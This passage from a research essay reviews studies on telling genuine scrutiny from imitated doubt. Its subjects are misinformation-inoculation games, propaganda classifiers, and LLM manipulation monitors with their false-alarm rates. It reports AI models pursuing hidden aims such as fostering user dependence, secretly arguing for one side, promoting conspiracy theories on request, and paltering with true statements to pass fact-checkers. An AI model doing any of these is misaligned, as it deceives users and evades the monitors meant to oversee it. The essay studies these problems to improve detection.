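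In 2017, Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker taught people how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, then showed them a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected the consensus on climate change. The lesson neutralized the petition's effect. This experiment is closer to our subject than most research on inoculation, because the petition was meant to make a settled question look open. But it didn't test whether the lesson would also make people dismiss a petition from real experts with a good case.

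FLICC has this problem too, because honest people do things that resemble every item on it. "Your study is too small" may be an impossible expectation or a fair complaint, depending on the study. People who accused the cigarette companies of hiding evidence were correctly alleging a conspiracy. To apply the list well, a student has to know enough about the subject to tell whether an expectation is impossible or an expert is fake. Without that knowledge, a student may flag any argument that looks like an example from the lesson.

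### What the games changed

Most of the dispute concerns two free online games. In *Bad News*, the player creates fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. It takes about 15 minutes and teaches six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, polarizing groups, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. People have played *Bad News* over a million times, and the British government and the World Health Organization have supported *Go Viral!*. Neither game has a level on posing as a questioner, although conspiracy theories and trolling often involve it.

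Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the games. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed the data from five of these papers. Players had rated headlines on seven-point scales, so the reanalysis used a measure of discrimination that draws on the whole scale: the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen true headline a better rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

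On average, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the games and by 0.09 among control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing. Chance could easily explain that difference. The tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.57 standard deviations among the players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The games seem to have made people more suspicious of headlines but not noticeably better at judging them.

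The original researchers had missed this partly because some left the ratings of true headlines out of their main analysis. Others compared how far the average ratings of true and false headlines fell, which can mislead. Suppose people believe 90% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, and then become more suspicious without getting any better at telling them apart. If their cutoff for believing a headline rises by half a standard deviation, they will believe 78% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Belief in false headlines has fallen by 20 points and belief in true ones by only 12, which looks like better judgment, but d′ is the same as before.

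These people would also get more answers right on a test where half the headlines are false, because they had been too trusting for that test. On a news feed where nine in ten headlines are true, their accuracy would fall from 85% to 76%.

In the largest of the reanalyzed studies, the 13,564 players did get slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, with discrimination rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But the two true headlines were about well-known events, and the researchers had made up the three false ones. A game can't easily make people doubt a widely reported event, so this test would miss most of the harm to belief in true headlines.

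*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data collected by four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. In total, 353 students rated 24 false tweets and 8 true ones before and after playing *Bad News* or Tetris. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51, and their ability to tell true tweets from false ones didn't change.

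### The inoculation researchers reply

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), who work on inoculation, answered with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination without increasing response bias. An earlier review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had also found an improvement, of about 0.20 standard deviations.

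The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says that the new analysis of 33 experiments moved him back toward thinking inoculation works. He hesitates because all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them doesn't help.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another large analysis, reaches the opposite conclusion. This preprint covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, and concludes that inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to call information false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it, without making them more suspicious. If so, some of their mistakes come from a lack of effort, which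 a lesson on deceptive techniques wouldn't fix.

The most favorable single result for *Bad News* came from a study of 1,002 people in India, whose discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations. They all rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Discrimination barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. Participants who saw the original order didn't improve either, so an easier second set doesn't seem to explain the first result.

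Seabrooke and colleagues planned their sample size to detect an improvement of at least 0.30 standard deviations and could have missed a smaller one. They also reused the Indian study's materials, which had only two true headlines in each set. With so few, one unlucky choice of headline can change the result.

Careful researchers keep getting opposite answers because they pool different experiments, and the test items may matter as much as the training. Suppose that 60% of imitations contain the invented phrase from earlier, "I'm just asking questions", and that people who take a course learn to flag every text containing it and nothing else. If the test compares imitations with plain news reports, only 5% of which contain the phrase, the graduates will have a d′ of 1.90, which is very good. If it compares imitations with honest doubts, 40% of which contain the phrase, the same graduates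 will have a d′ of only 0.51. The first test leaves out the people the training would harm, whose honest doubts would be flagged as imitations.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* comes closer to testing whether people can tell imitation from scrutiny. Participants judged true and false statements that supported climate action, and true and false statements that favored delaying it. True statements in favor of delay are a fair stand-in for honest doubts, because they are accurate but come from the side the training warns about. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favor of delay, by 0.11 standard deviations, and had no meaningful effect on their judgments of the other three kinds. The result is encouraging, but it is small and exploratory, and the items were statements of fact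 instead of questions or appeals to independence.

Practice with feedback might work better than rules. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the game *Bad News* teaches little about how to recognize true news, and that reputable newspapers also use some of the techniques it covers, such as polarizing coverage. People can often tell true headlines from false ones without being able to say how, so they may learn more from examples with feedback than from a list of techniques. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues tried adding feedback exercises to the games in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary, discrimination between true and false news rose by 0.06 standard deviations in a group that played *Bad News* and then did the exercises, and didn't clearly change in a group that only played.

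That is a very small gain, and *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) reports an even weaker result. Some of the 282 participants practiced judging true and false headlines with feedback, but they ended up no better at judging new headlines than those who had played *Bad News* or done nothing.

Training that works in an experiment still has to reach people, and its effect has to last. Roozenbeek and colleagues used Twitter ads to show a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation to people who followed accounts that had posted misinformation. They found no meaningful change in what these users posted. But they estimate that only about 7.5% of these users saw an ad, so the result is weak evidence about whether the video works. They also cite earlier research in which the video's benefit faded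 within 48 hours.

### When warnings lower belief in the truth

Stafford cites a 2024 study by Emma Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against inoculation, but the researchers tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news reports about misinformation, not inoculation. More than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong each saw one of six social media posts, or none, and then rated the accuracy of several true and false political claims.

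Three of the posts followed common practice, and three were meant to improve on it. For example, the usual media literacy post gave tips for spotting misinformation, while the new one gave tips for spotting slanted news. Hoes and colleagues hoped the new post would teach people to weigh sources without making them doubt everything. The table shows how American participants' accuracy ratings differed from those of people who saw no such post.

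| Post | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stresses who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that stresses the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting slanted news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News report on misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, with context on how rare misinformation is | −0.27 | −0.13 |

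Contrary to their designers' aim, the tips on slanted news lowered belief in true claims, though the effect was barely statistically significant, and had no clear effect on belief in false ones. The ordinary news report lowered belief in both about equally. Only the two fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false claims, and a change in bias can distort this kind of measure.

The results in Poland were broadly similar. In Hong Kong, the effects were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. A single warning therefore probably does little lasting damage, but people who see such warnings every week may not have time to recover.

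### Checking the source

Another approach is to teach people to find out who is making an argument before they evaluate it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by its appearance, references and self-description. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look the site up in other sources, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

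One of the sites offered what looked like neutral research on the minimum wage, but a public relations firm that worked for the restaurant industry was behind it. Readers could not have learned this from the site itself, however carefully they read it. The tobacco industry's front groups hid their backing in the same way. Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment suggests that people can discount a leading question once they know the questioner's interest.

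Schools can teach lateral reading, which involves looking up a source's publisher. Wineburg and colleagues tested a six-lesson course with 499 high school students, and those who took it improved more at evaluating online sources than those in ordinary classes. A search for the publisher's name is more likely to turn up an independent description than a search for the story itself, which is what people did in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

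Still, lateral reading reveals a source's reputation, not its willingness to change its mind. Someone who looked up Michael Siegel, the tobacco-control researcher who criticized his own side, might have found the accusation that he took tobacco money and stopped there. A reader who looked up the CDC in November 2025 would have found a long record of reliable advice, but would have learned that pediatricians rejected its new page on vaccines and autism only by searching for reactions to it. An anonymous resident writing about the town's water has no reputation to check. Knowing which company made a chatbot does little to help readers judge whether a particular doubt it raises is sound, so they have to check the claims instead.

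### Prompting people to think for themselves

Some training itself uses skeptical language. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) reports four experiments in which about 2,000 Americans read false claims that a fictional virus had been created as a bioweapon or that genetically modified food causes cancer. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the claims that came with scientific references. This fits Merton's worry about borrowed scientific authority.

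The researchers then tried short writing exercises. One group gave examples of how science had benefited humanity. Another, according to The Journalist's Resource, described people "needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust" the media or other sources. The second exercise reduced belief in the false claims, but the first didn't.

Every claim in these experiments was false, so a person who disbelieved everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't establish that "think for yourself" protects people from pseudoscience. Testing whether the exercise improved people's judgment would also have required accurate articles, such as one about a real vaccine. Participants also couldn't check the article against other sources, as a critical thinker often would.

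A reminder not to trust blindly leads people to doubt a fake article about a bioweapon when they read the reminder first. The same reminder might also lead them to doubt a public health notice if they read that next instead.

Answering particular claims may work better than encouraging general skepticism. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a review of 56 samples with almost 28,000 people, puts the average reduction in conspiracy beliefs at only 0.16 standard deviations, but estimates that combining several good practices, such as checking specific claims and tailoring the message to the belief, could raise it above 0.3. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, also singles out direct fact-checking and alternative explanations. Lower belief doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, though, because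 a scale that measured only belief in conspiracies would count it as a success if someone rejected both the real Watergate conspiracy and the claim that the Moon landings were faked.

### Learning how a model persuades

People can also learn about the persuader. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They first predict the next word, then imitate model answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. Along the way, they write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

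The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. A person with an even chance of being persuaded after the video would have had a 37% chance after the tutorial. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

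Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the honest appeal for charity. This looks like the familiar change in bias, since people who had learned to say no to chatbots would show the same pattern. Fan and colleagues see signs of discernment in the amounts people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity (about $72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But the tutorial also affected who agreed to pay, so the groups may not be comparable.

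Refusing a request is also different from judging an argument. None of the chatbots tried to make participants doubt a well-supported claim, and someone who has learned not to hand over money may still be persuaded by a question like "What were they hiding?"

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers tested people on skeptical language. They used headlines, tweets, factual claims and requests for money. The items that came closest were Cook and colleagues' petition, which had no honest counterpart, and the climate statements, which had honest counterparts but weren't phrased as doubts.

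The missing experiment needs genuine and imitated doubts that match in subject, length and tone. Debate transcripts wouldn't be enough, because both advocates have to defend an assigned answer whatever they learn. Researchers could give two groups of writers the same report on an unfamiliar question with a known answer. They would pay the first group for reaching the right answer, letting them change their minds, and the second for persuading readers of an assigned answer. Everyone would write their doubts about the report, receive a reply from its authors, and respond. The assigned answer should be right half the time, so that trainees couldn't do well just by spotting wrong conclusions.

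An experiment could divide trainees into three groups. One would learn the FLICC list, another would learn practical tests, such as asking what would change the doubter's mind, and a third would spend the same time on an unrelated game. All of them would then judge doubts on subjects the training hadn't covered, with some seeing only the first message and others seeing the whole exchange. If imitation and scrutiny differ mainly in how people respond to an answer, training should help those who see the whole exchange much more, and may only make the others more suspicious.

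The researchers would report hits and false alarms separately, along with d′ and c. If training raised hits from 70% to 80% and left false alarms at 30%, d′ would rise from 1.05 to 1.37. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large, they would need about 550 judgments of each kind of doubt in each group, or roughly 30 people per group, each judging 20 genuine and 20 imitated doubts. They would actually need several times as many people, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other and some doubts are harder to classify than others, but still far fewer than took part in many of the studies of *Bad News*.

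## Can monitors detect it in what a model writes?

Monitors can often recognize blatant manipulation in a model's writing, but none of the studies below shows that they can tell real scrutiny from an imitation of it. A classifier for doubt agreed poorly with experts on model-written text. Models that rate manipulation do well on obvious cases and much worse on borderline ones. Fact-checking systems tend to skip questions and appeals to independent thinking.

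Automated monitors would be useful because users notice so little. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants discussed public policy with Gemini while it secretly argued for one side, then rated how balanced and objective it had been. It averaged 3.70 out of 5 when it had only this hidden goal, and 3.50 when it also had instructions to manipulate.

### Classifiers that label doubt

In 2020, SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, included a contest to find propaganda in news articles. Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, list the 14 techniques that the software had to recognize. One was doubt, which they define as "questioning the credibility of someone or something". Their example is "Can the same be said for the Obama Administration?"

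An auditor's report would be full of doubt by that definition. The contest also gave software little chance to learn to tell fair doubt from unfair. In the task of naming the technique in a passage, the organizers had already marked every passage as propaganda, so none contained honest doubt for comparison. They also left out techniques that nobody could judge from the article alone, such as presenting only the evidence for one side, as the critic did by checking only the studies that favored a drug.

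Six professional annotators labeled 536 articles containing 8,981 propaganda passages. Two of them independently read each article, then met with a third person to settle doubtful cases. Their agreement with the final labels averaged 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) puts the annotators' agreement before those meetings, on both the passage and its technique, at only 0.24 to 0.28.

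*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), which introduced most of these articles, notes that doubt often came with name-calling or emotionally loaded language. More than four-fifths of its articles came from outlets that a media-rating site considered propagandistic. Software trained on them could do fairly well by learning to spot insults or the style of certain websites, but it might then miss politely worded doubt. In Wood and Douglas's study, the conspiracist comments were the more polite ones.

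Contests like this usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The best systems in 2020 scored about 0.62 out of a possible 1 across all the techniques, according to Jose and colleagues.

A larger SemEval contest in 2023 covered 23 techniques in several languages. Its organizers classed casting doubt as an attack on reputation and defined it as questioning the character or attributes of someone or something. "Who picked the laboratory?" probably fits that definition better than "your study is too small", which criticizes the evidence. *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* (2023) reports that doubt was one of the most common techniques, with 15.6% of the labels. *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task* (2023) gives the leading system's overall F1 as 0.36 to 0.55 for languages it had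 trained on and 0.26 to 0.45 for others. Its developers report in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) that the system struggled with the rarer techniques, so it may have done better than average on doubt.

*Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) describes a training method to address this imbalance, in which some techniques are much rarer than others. But better training can't make up for labels that people disagree about. In *ProBel* (2026), a newer collection with the same number of techniques, individual annotators' agreement with the final labels was still only about 0.54.

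The datasets can also contain too few examples of doubt to measure detection reliably. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) uses 1,266 news articles about two events in India. Of the 3,922 labeled passages in those articles, 149 are marked as doubt, and only 25 of these are in the test set. If a classifier found 15 of the 25, its true detection rate could be from about 39% to 79%.

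Jose and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about text that models write. They trained a separate classifier for each of six techniques, including doubt, using the articles from the earlier research. On sentences from the news, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.82. They then had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write articles, and three experts labeled 200 of Llama's articles. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about doubt, and the doubt classifier agreed poorly with the experts. Jose and colleagues therefore left doubt out of the rest of their analysis, including their comparison of the techniques that people and models use.

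The researchers had much more success with a classifier that judged whether a whole article was propaganda. It flagged 99% of the propaganda from GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of Llama's. When the researchers asked for ordinary articles instead, it flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. In two batches of 100 Llama articles, human annotators agreed with the classifier on 90 and 93. But the researchers had openly asked for propaganda, which tends to be easy to recognize. An article made up of calm questions about what the government did with its earlier samples may not look like propaganda.

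### Models that rate manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues gave a language model a few examples and had it look for their eight manipulative tactics. To check its ratings, they had crowd workers, experts and their own team annotate 499 replies. The crowd workers provided 5,401 annotations.

The rater was right on 94.8% of clear examples labeled by professors who study influence. It found 93.8% of the real cases, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the rater had flagged, with up to 100 for each tactic. On this set, the rater agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time, and 69.9% of its flags were correct. The set included no replies that obviously lacked the tactic, so the rater should do better in ordinary use.

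All of these figures combine the eight tactics, and Akbulut and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the two that involve doubt. A rater could do much worse on one tactic and still have a high combined accuracy. If each tactic made up an eighth of the clear examples, 99% accuracy on seven tactics and 65% on the eighth would average about 94.8%.

Experts also labeled a small number of the harder replies. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the automated rater and −0.05 with ordinary annotators. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the rater had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have, but 0.15 is still very low. Without labels that people can agree on, nobody can say how accurate a monitor is on borderline cases, and imitation of scrutiny is likely to be borderline.

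In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more everyday conversations. They call their framework PUPPET. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden aim, which was sometimes harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) and sometimes meant to help.

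Two trained people rated 17 of these conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale. They gave exactly the same score only 35% of the time, but their scores were often close, and their agreement was 0.61. An automated rater given the same instructions correlated with the human ratings at 0.57. With so few conversations, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The automated rater also gave much lower scores than people did to conversations in which GPT-4o had a hidden aim. When rating how strongly GPT-4o pursued such an aim, people gave these conversations an average of 4.54 out of 5, while the automated rater gave them 2.17. For conversations without a hidden aim, the averages were 1.42 and 1.17. The automated rater's scores were still higher on average when there was a hidden aim, but a monitor that flagged only scores of 4 or 5 would have missed most of those conversations.

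Naming the tactic was harder still, and the two people chose the same label for 55% of 98 replies. The only tactic on their list that resembles casting doubt is gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own perceptions. Shen and colleagues give the example "Are you sure that's really what you want?", which a good financial adviser might also ask a client.

Manipulation can also work by removing doubt. Shen and colleagues let participants ask, among other questions, whether companies can be trusted with their data. The study measured belief that companies generally act in users' best interests, so a model with the harmful aim would presumably have tried to reassure people. A monitor that looked for skeptical language could miss that reassurance and flag an honest model for warning them.

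### Does detecting a tactic show that it worked?

Shen and colleagues also applied nine measures from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion to all 1,035 conversations. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Yet a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a conversation moved someone toward the harmful belief.

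Part of this failure may come from the comparison, which counted movement in either direction. Someone who distrusted the model and moved away from its position counted as much as someone it persuaded. GPT-4o also produced all the ratings, although it had taken part in the conversations.

Asking models to predict each person's final belief worked better. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But the models also had the person's initial rating, which helps because someone who starts near one end of a scale has more room to move toward the other.

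Tactic detectors can still be useful despite these results, because a company may want to stop its model from trying to mislead people even when it fails. But if fewer replies are flagged, that doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues' comparison of instructions also suggests that the number of flagged replies and the model's persuasiveness can change separately.

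### What fact-checkers leave out

A monitor could instead ignore tactics and check whether the model's statements are true. The system that Costello and colleagues used in their experiments on conspiracy theories worked in four steps:

1. A model extracted specific factual claims from each reply and left out opinions, advice and rhetoric.
2. It kept only concrete claims that someone could check. It discarded vague generalities, inferences, political judgments, truisms and "meta-epistemic statements", which are statements about knowledge itself.
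3. It worked out which side each remaining claim supported.
4. Another model searched the web and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

In the last of the four experiments, only about half of the extracted claims (31,769 out of 60,979) were fact-checked. Leaving out claims such as "people should question everything" is a sensible way to measure accuracy, since a fact-checker can't verify them. But a reply made up entirely of such claims would get no accuracy score.

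In one of the two letters about the town's tap water, the resident makes claims about where the samples came from and how lead gets into the water, which a fact-checker can investigate. The other letter is vaguer and contains almost nothing to check. If the first resident is wrong about where the samples came from, the fact-checker will penalize that letter and pass the vaguer one, even though only the first resident proposed a real test.

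A monitor could rewrite each question as the claim it seems to suggest, so that "What happened to the earlier samples?" becomes "Somebody hid the earlier samples." Models have some ability to do this. Costello and colleagues had five models judge whether participants' social media posts supported or opposed a conspiracy theory, including posts that mainly raised questions. On a sample of 150 posts, the models agreed with one researcher's labels 87% of the time. That figure covers all kinds of posts, and questions may be harder to judge than average. Rewriting questions would also attribute accusations to people who only wanted an answer.

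Paltering can also get past a fact-checker. The table compares conversations in which GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory with those in which it argued against one. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen debunking conversation would have a higher accuracy score than a randomly chosen promoting one, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Chance would give 50%.

| GPT-4o | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking | Debunker scores higher |
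|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 71% |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 82% |
| Told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | 61% |

Claim checking distinguishes deceptive arguments from honest ones fairly well when the model is free to invent evidence. It does little better than guessing when the model has to mislead with true statements, although GPT-4o was also much less persuasive when limited to true statements.

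A monitor could check an argument's conclusion as well as its individual claims. Costello and colleagues checked the theories their participants had chosen, and their system rated 91% of them false and 2% true. A monitor that compared each argument with such a rating could catch a model that used true but misleading claims to support a false theory. But this only works when the accepted answer is right. In the early 1980s, the monitor would have wrongly flagged Marshall and Warren's argument that bacteria cause ulcers.

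### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate monitor will raise many false alarms if imitation is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a model's replies imitate scrutiny, and that a monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the other replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it catches 40 of the 50 imitations but also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

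The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate and on how common imitation is:

| Replies that imitate scrutiny | False alarm rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |

Monitors may be able to keep false alarms rare in ordinary conversation. Akbulut and colleagues' rater flagged only 1.9% of Gemini's purely helpful replies, so its false alarm rate there was at most 1.9%, although doubt was overrepresented among those flags.

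A monitor's overall false alarm rate can also be low even when it wrongly flags much of the genuine scrutiny it sees. In the example with 95 false alarms, suppose that 150 of the 950 other replies contain genuine scrutiny and 800 contain no doubt. The monitor could flag 75 of the replies with genuine scrutiny and 20 of the rest. Its overall false alarm rate would still be 10%, but it would flag half of all genuine scrutiny. Developers can catch this problem by reporting the false alarm rate for replies with genuine scrutiny separately.

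A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the monitor. If a reviewer with the same error rates looked at all 135 flagged replies, about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would catch only 64% of the imitations. In practice, when the monitor mistakes an honest doubt for an imitation, many reviewers probably will too, so the improvement would be smaller.

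The same monitor could be more useful for comparing models than for judging single replies. If imitation rose from 5% to 15% of replies after an update, the share of replies the monitor flagged would rise from 13.5% to 20.5%. That difference would be easy to see in a few thousand replies, even though individual flags would still often be wrong. Both versions of the model would need to answer the same questions, because a model should express more doubt when asked about weaker evidence.

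### Comparing how a model treats each side

Researchers could also test for uneven standards directly with a symmetry check, in which a model argues both sides of a question, or evaluates evidence for both, and the researchers compare the standards it applies. For example, they could write 100 summaries of drug trials that favor the drug, then copy each one with the same methods but the opposite result. The model would evaluate each version in a separate conversation. If it criticized 70 of the favorable summaries for missing patients but only 20 of the unfavorable ones, it would be applying its standard unevenly. A difference of 45 to 35 could easily be due to chance.

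With this test, nobody has to decide whether a doubt sounds sincere. It can still mislead, because a surprising result deserves a harder look. A good reviewer will search for mistakes more carefully if a trial finds that sugar pills cure cancer than if it finds no effect. The test therefore works best when both results would be about equally believable. It would also miss a model that held both sides to an impossible standard, or one that behaved well on trial summaries but became selective when a user wanted a certain answer.

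None of the studies in this section ran a check like this. Costello and colleagues came closest by having the same models argue for and against conspiracy theories. Standard GPT-4o made false claims about five times as often when promoting the theories as when arguing against them. But nearly all of the theories were false, so it had less true evidence to use in promoting them. The comparison also measured the accuracy of its claims, so it could miss a model that demands far more proof from one side without saying anything false.

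Debate transcripts would be a good place to start, because copies of the same model often defend opposite answers. In the GPT-4 debate about the Russian spy, the copy defending the wrong answer objected that the text had "no explicit evidence" for the other side. Researchers could count how often each copy made that objection and check whether its own case met the same standard.

### What developers ask of their models

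Developers also try to prevent manipulation by training models to follow written rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments. It counts false impressions created through selective framing or technically true statements as deception, which covers paltering. It also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users toward an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis, and to respect people's right to make up their own minds.

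A model that follows these rules will sometimes tell users to check a claim themselves, so a monitor that flags appeals to independent thinking could penalize it for following them. A model that breaks the rules could use the same words after presenting only one side. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to look at what the model left out.

Costello and colleagues' last experiment gives some idea of how models behave when their instructions conflict with such rules. When told to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in 21%. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, a far smaller share than for the other models. The experiment mostly tests honesty, so it doesn't show how well any of the models follow the rules about independent thinking, and newer versions may behave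 differently.

Rules added to a model's instructions can have very different effects. Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But when Jose and colleagues told it to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda, and a user then asked for propaganda, their classifier still flagged 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda. GPT-4o evidently followed the user's request over the rule it contradicted. Further training worked better on Llama 3.1. The researchers trained it on pairs of articles about the same subject to prefer the one without propaganda, which significantly reduced the propaganda it wrote on request.
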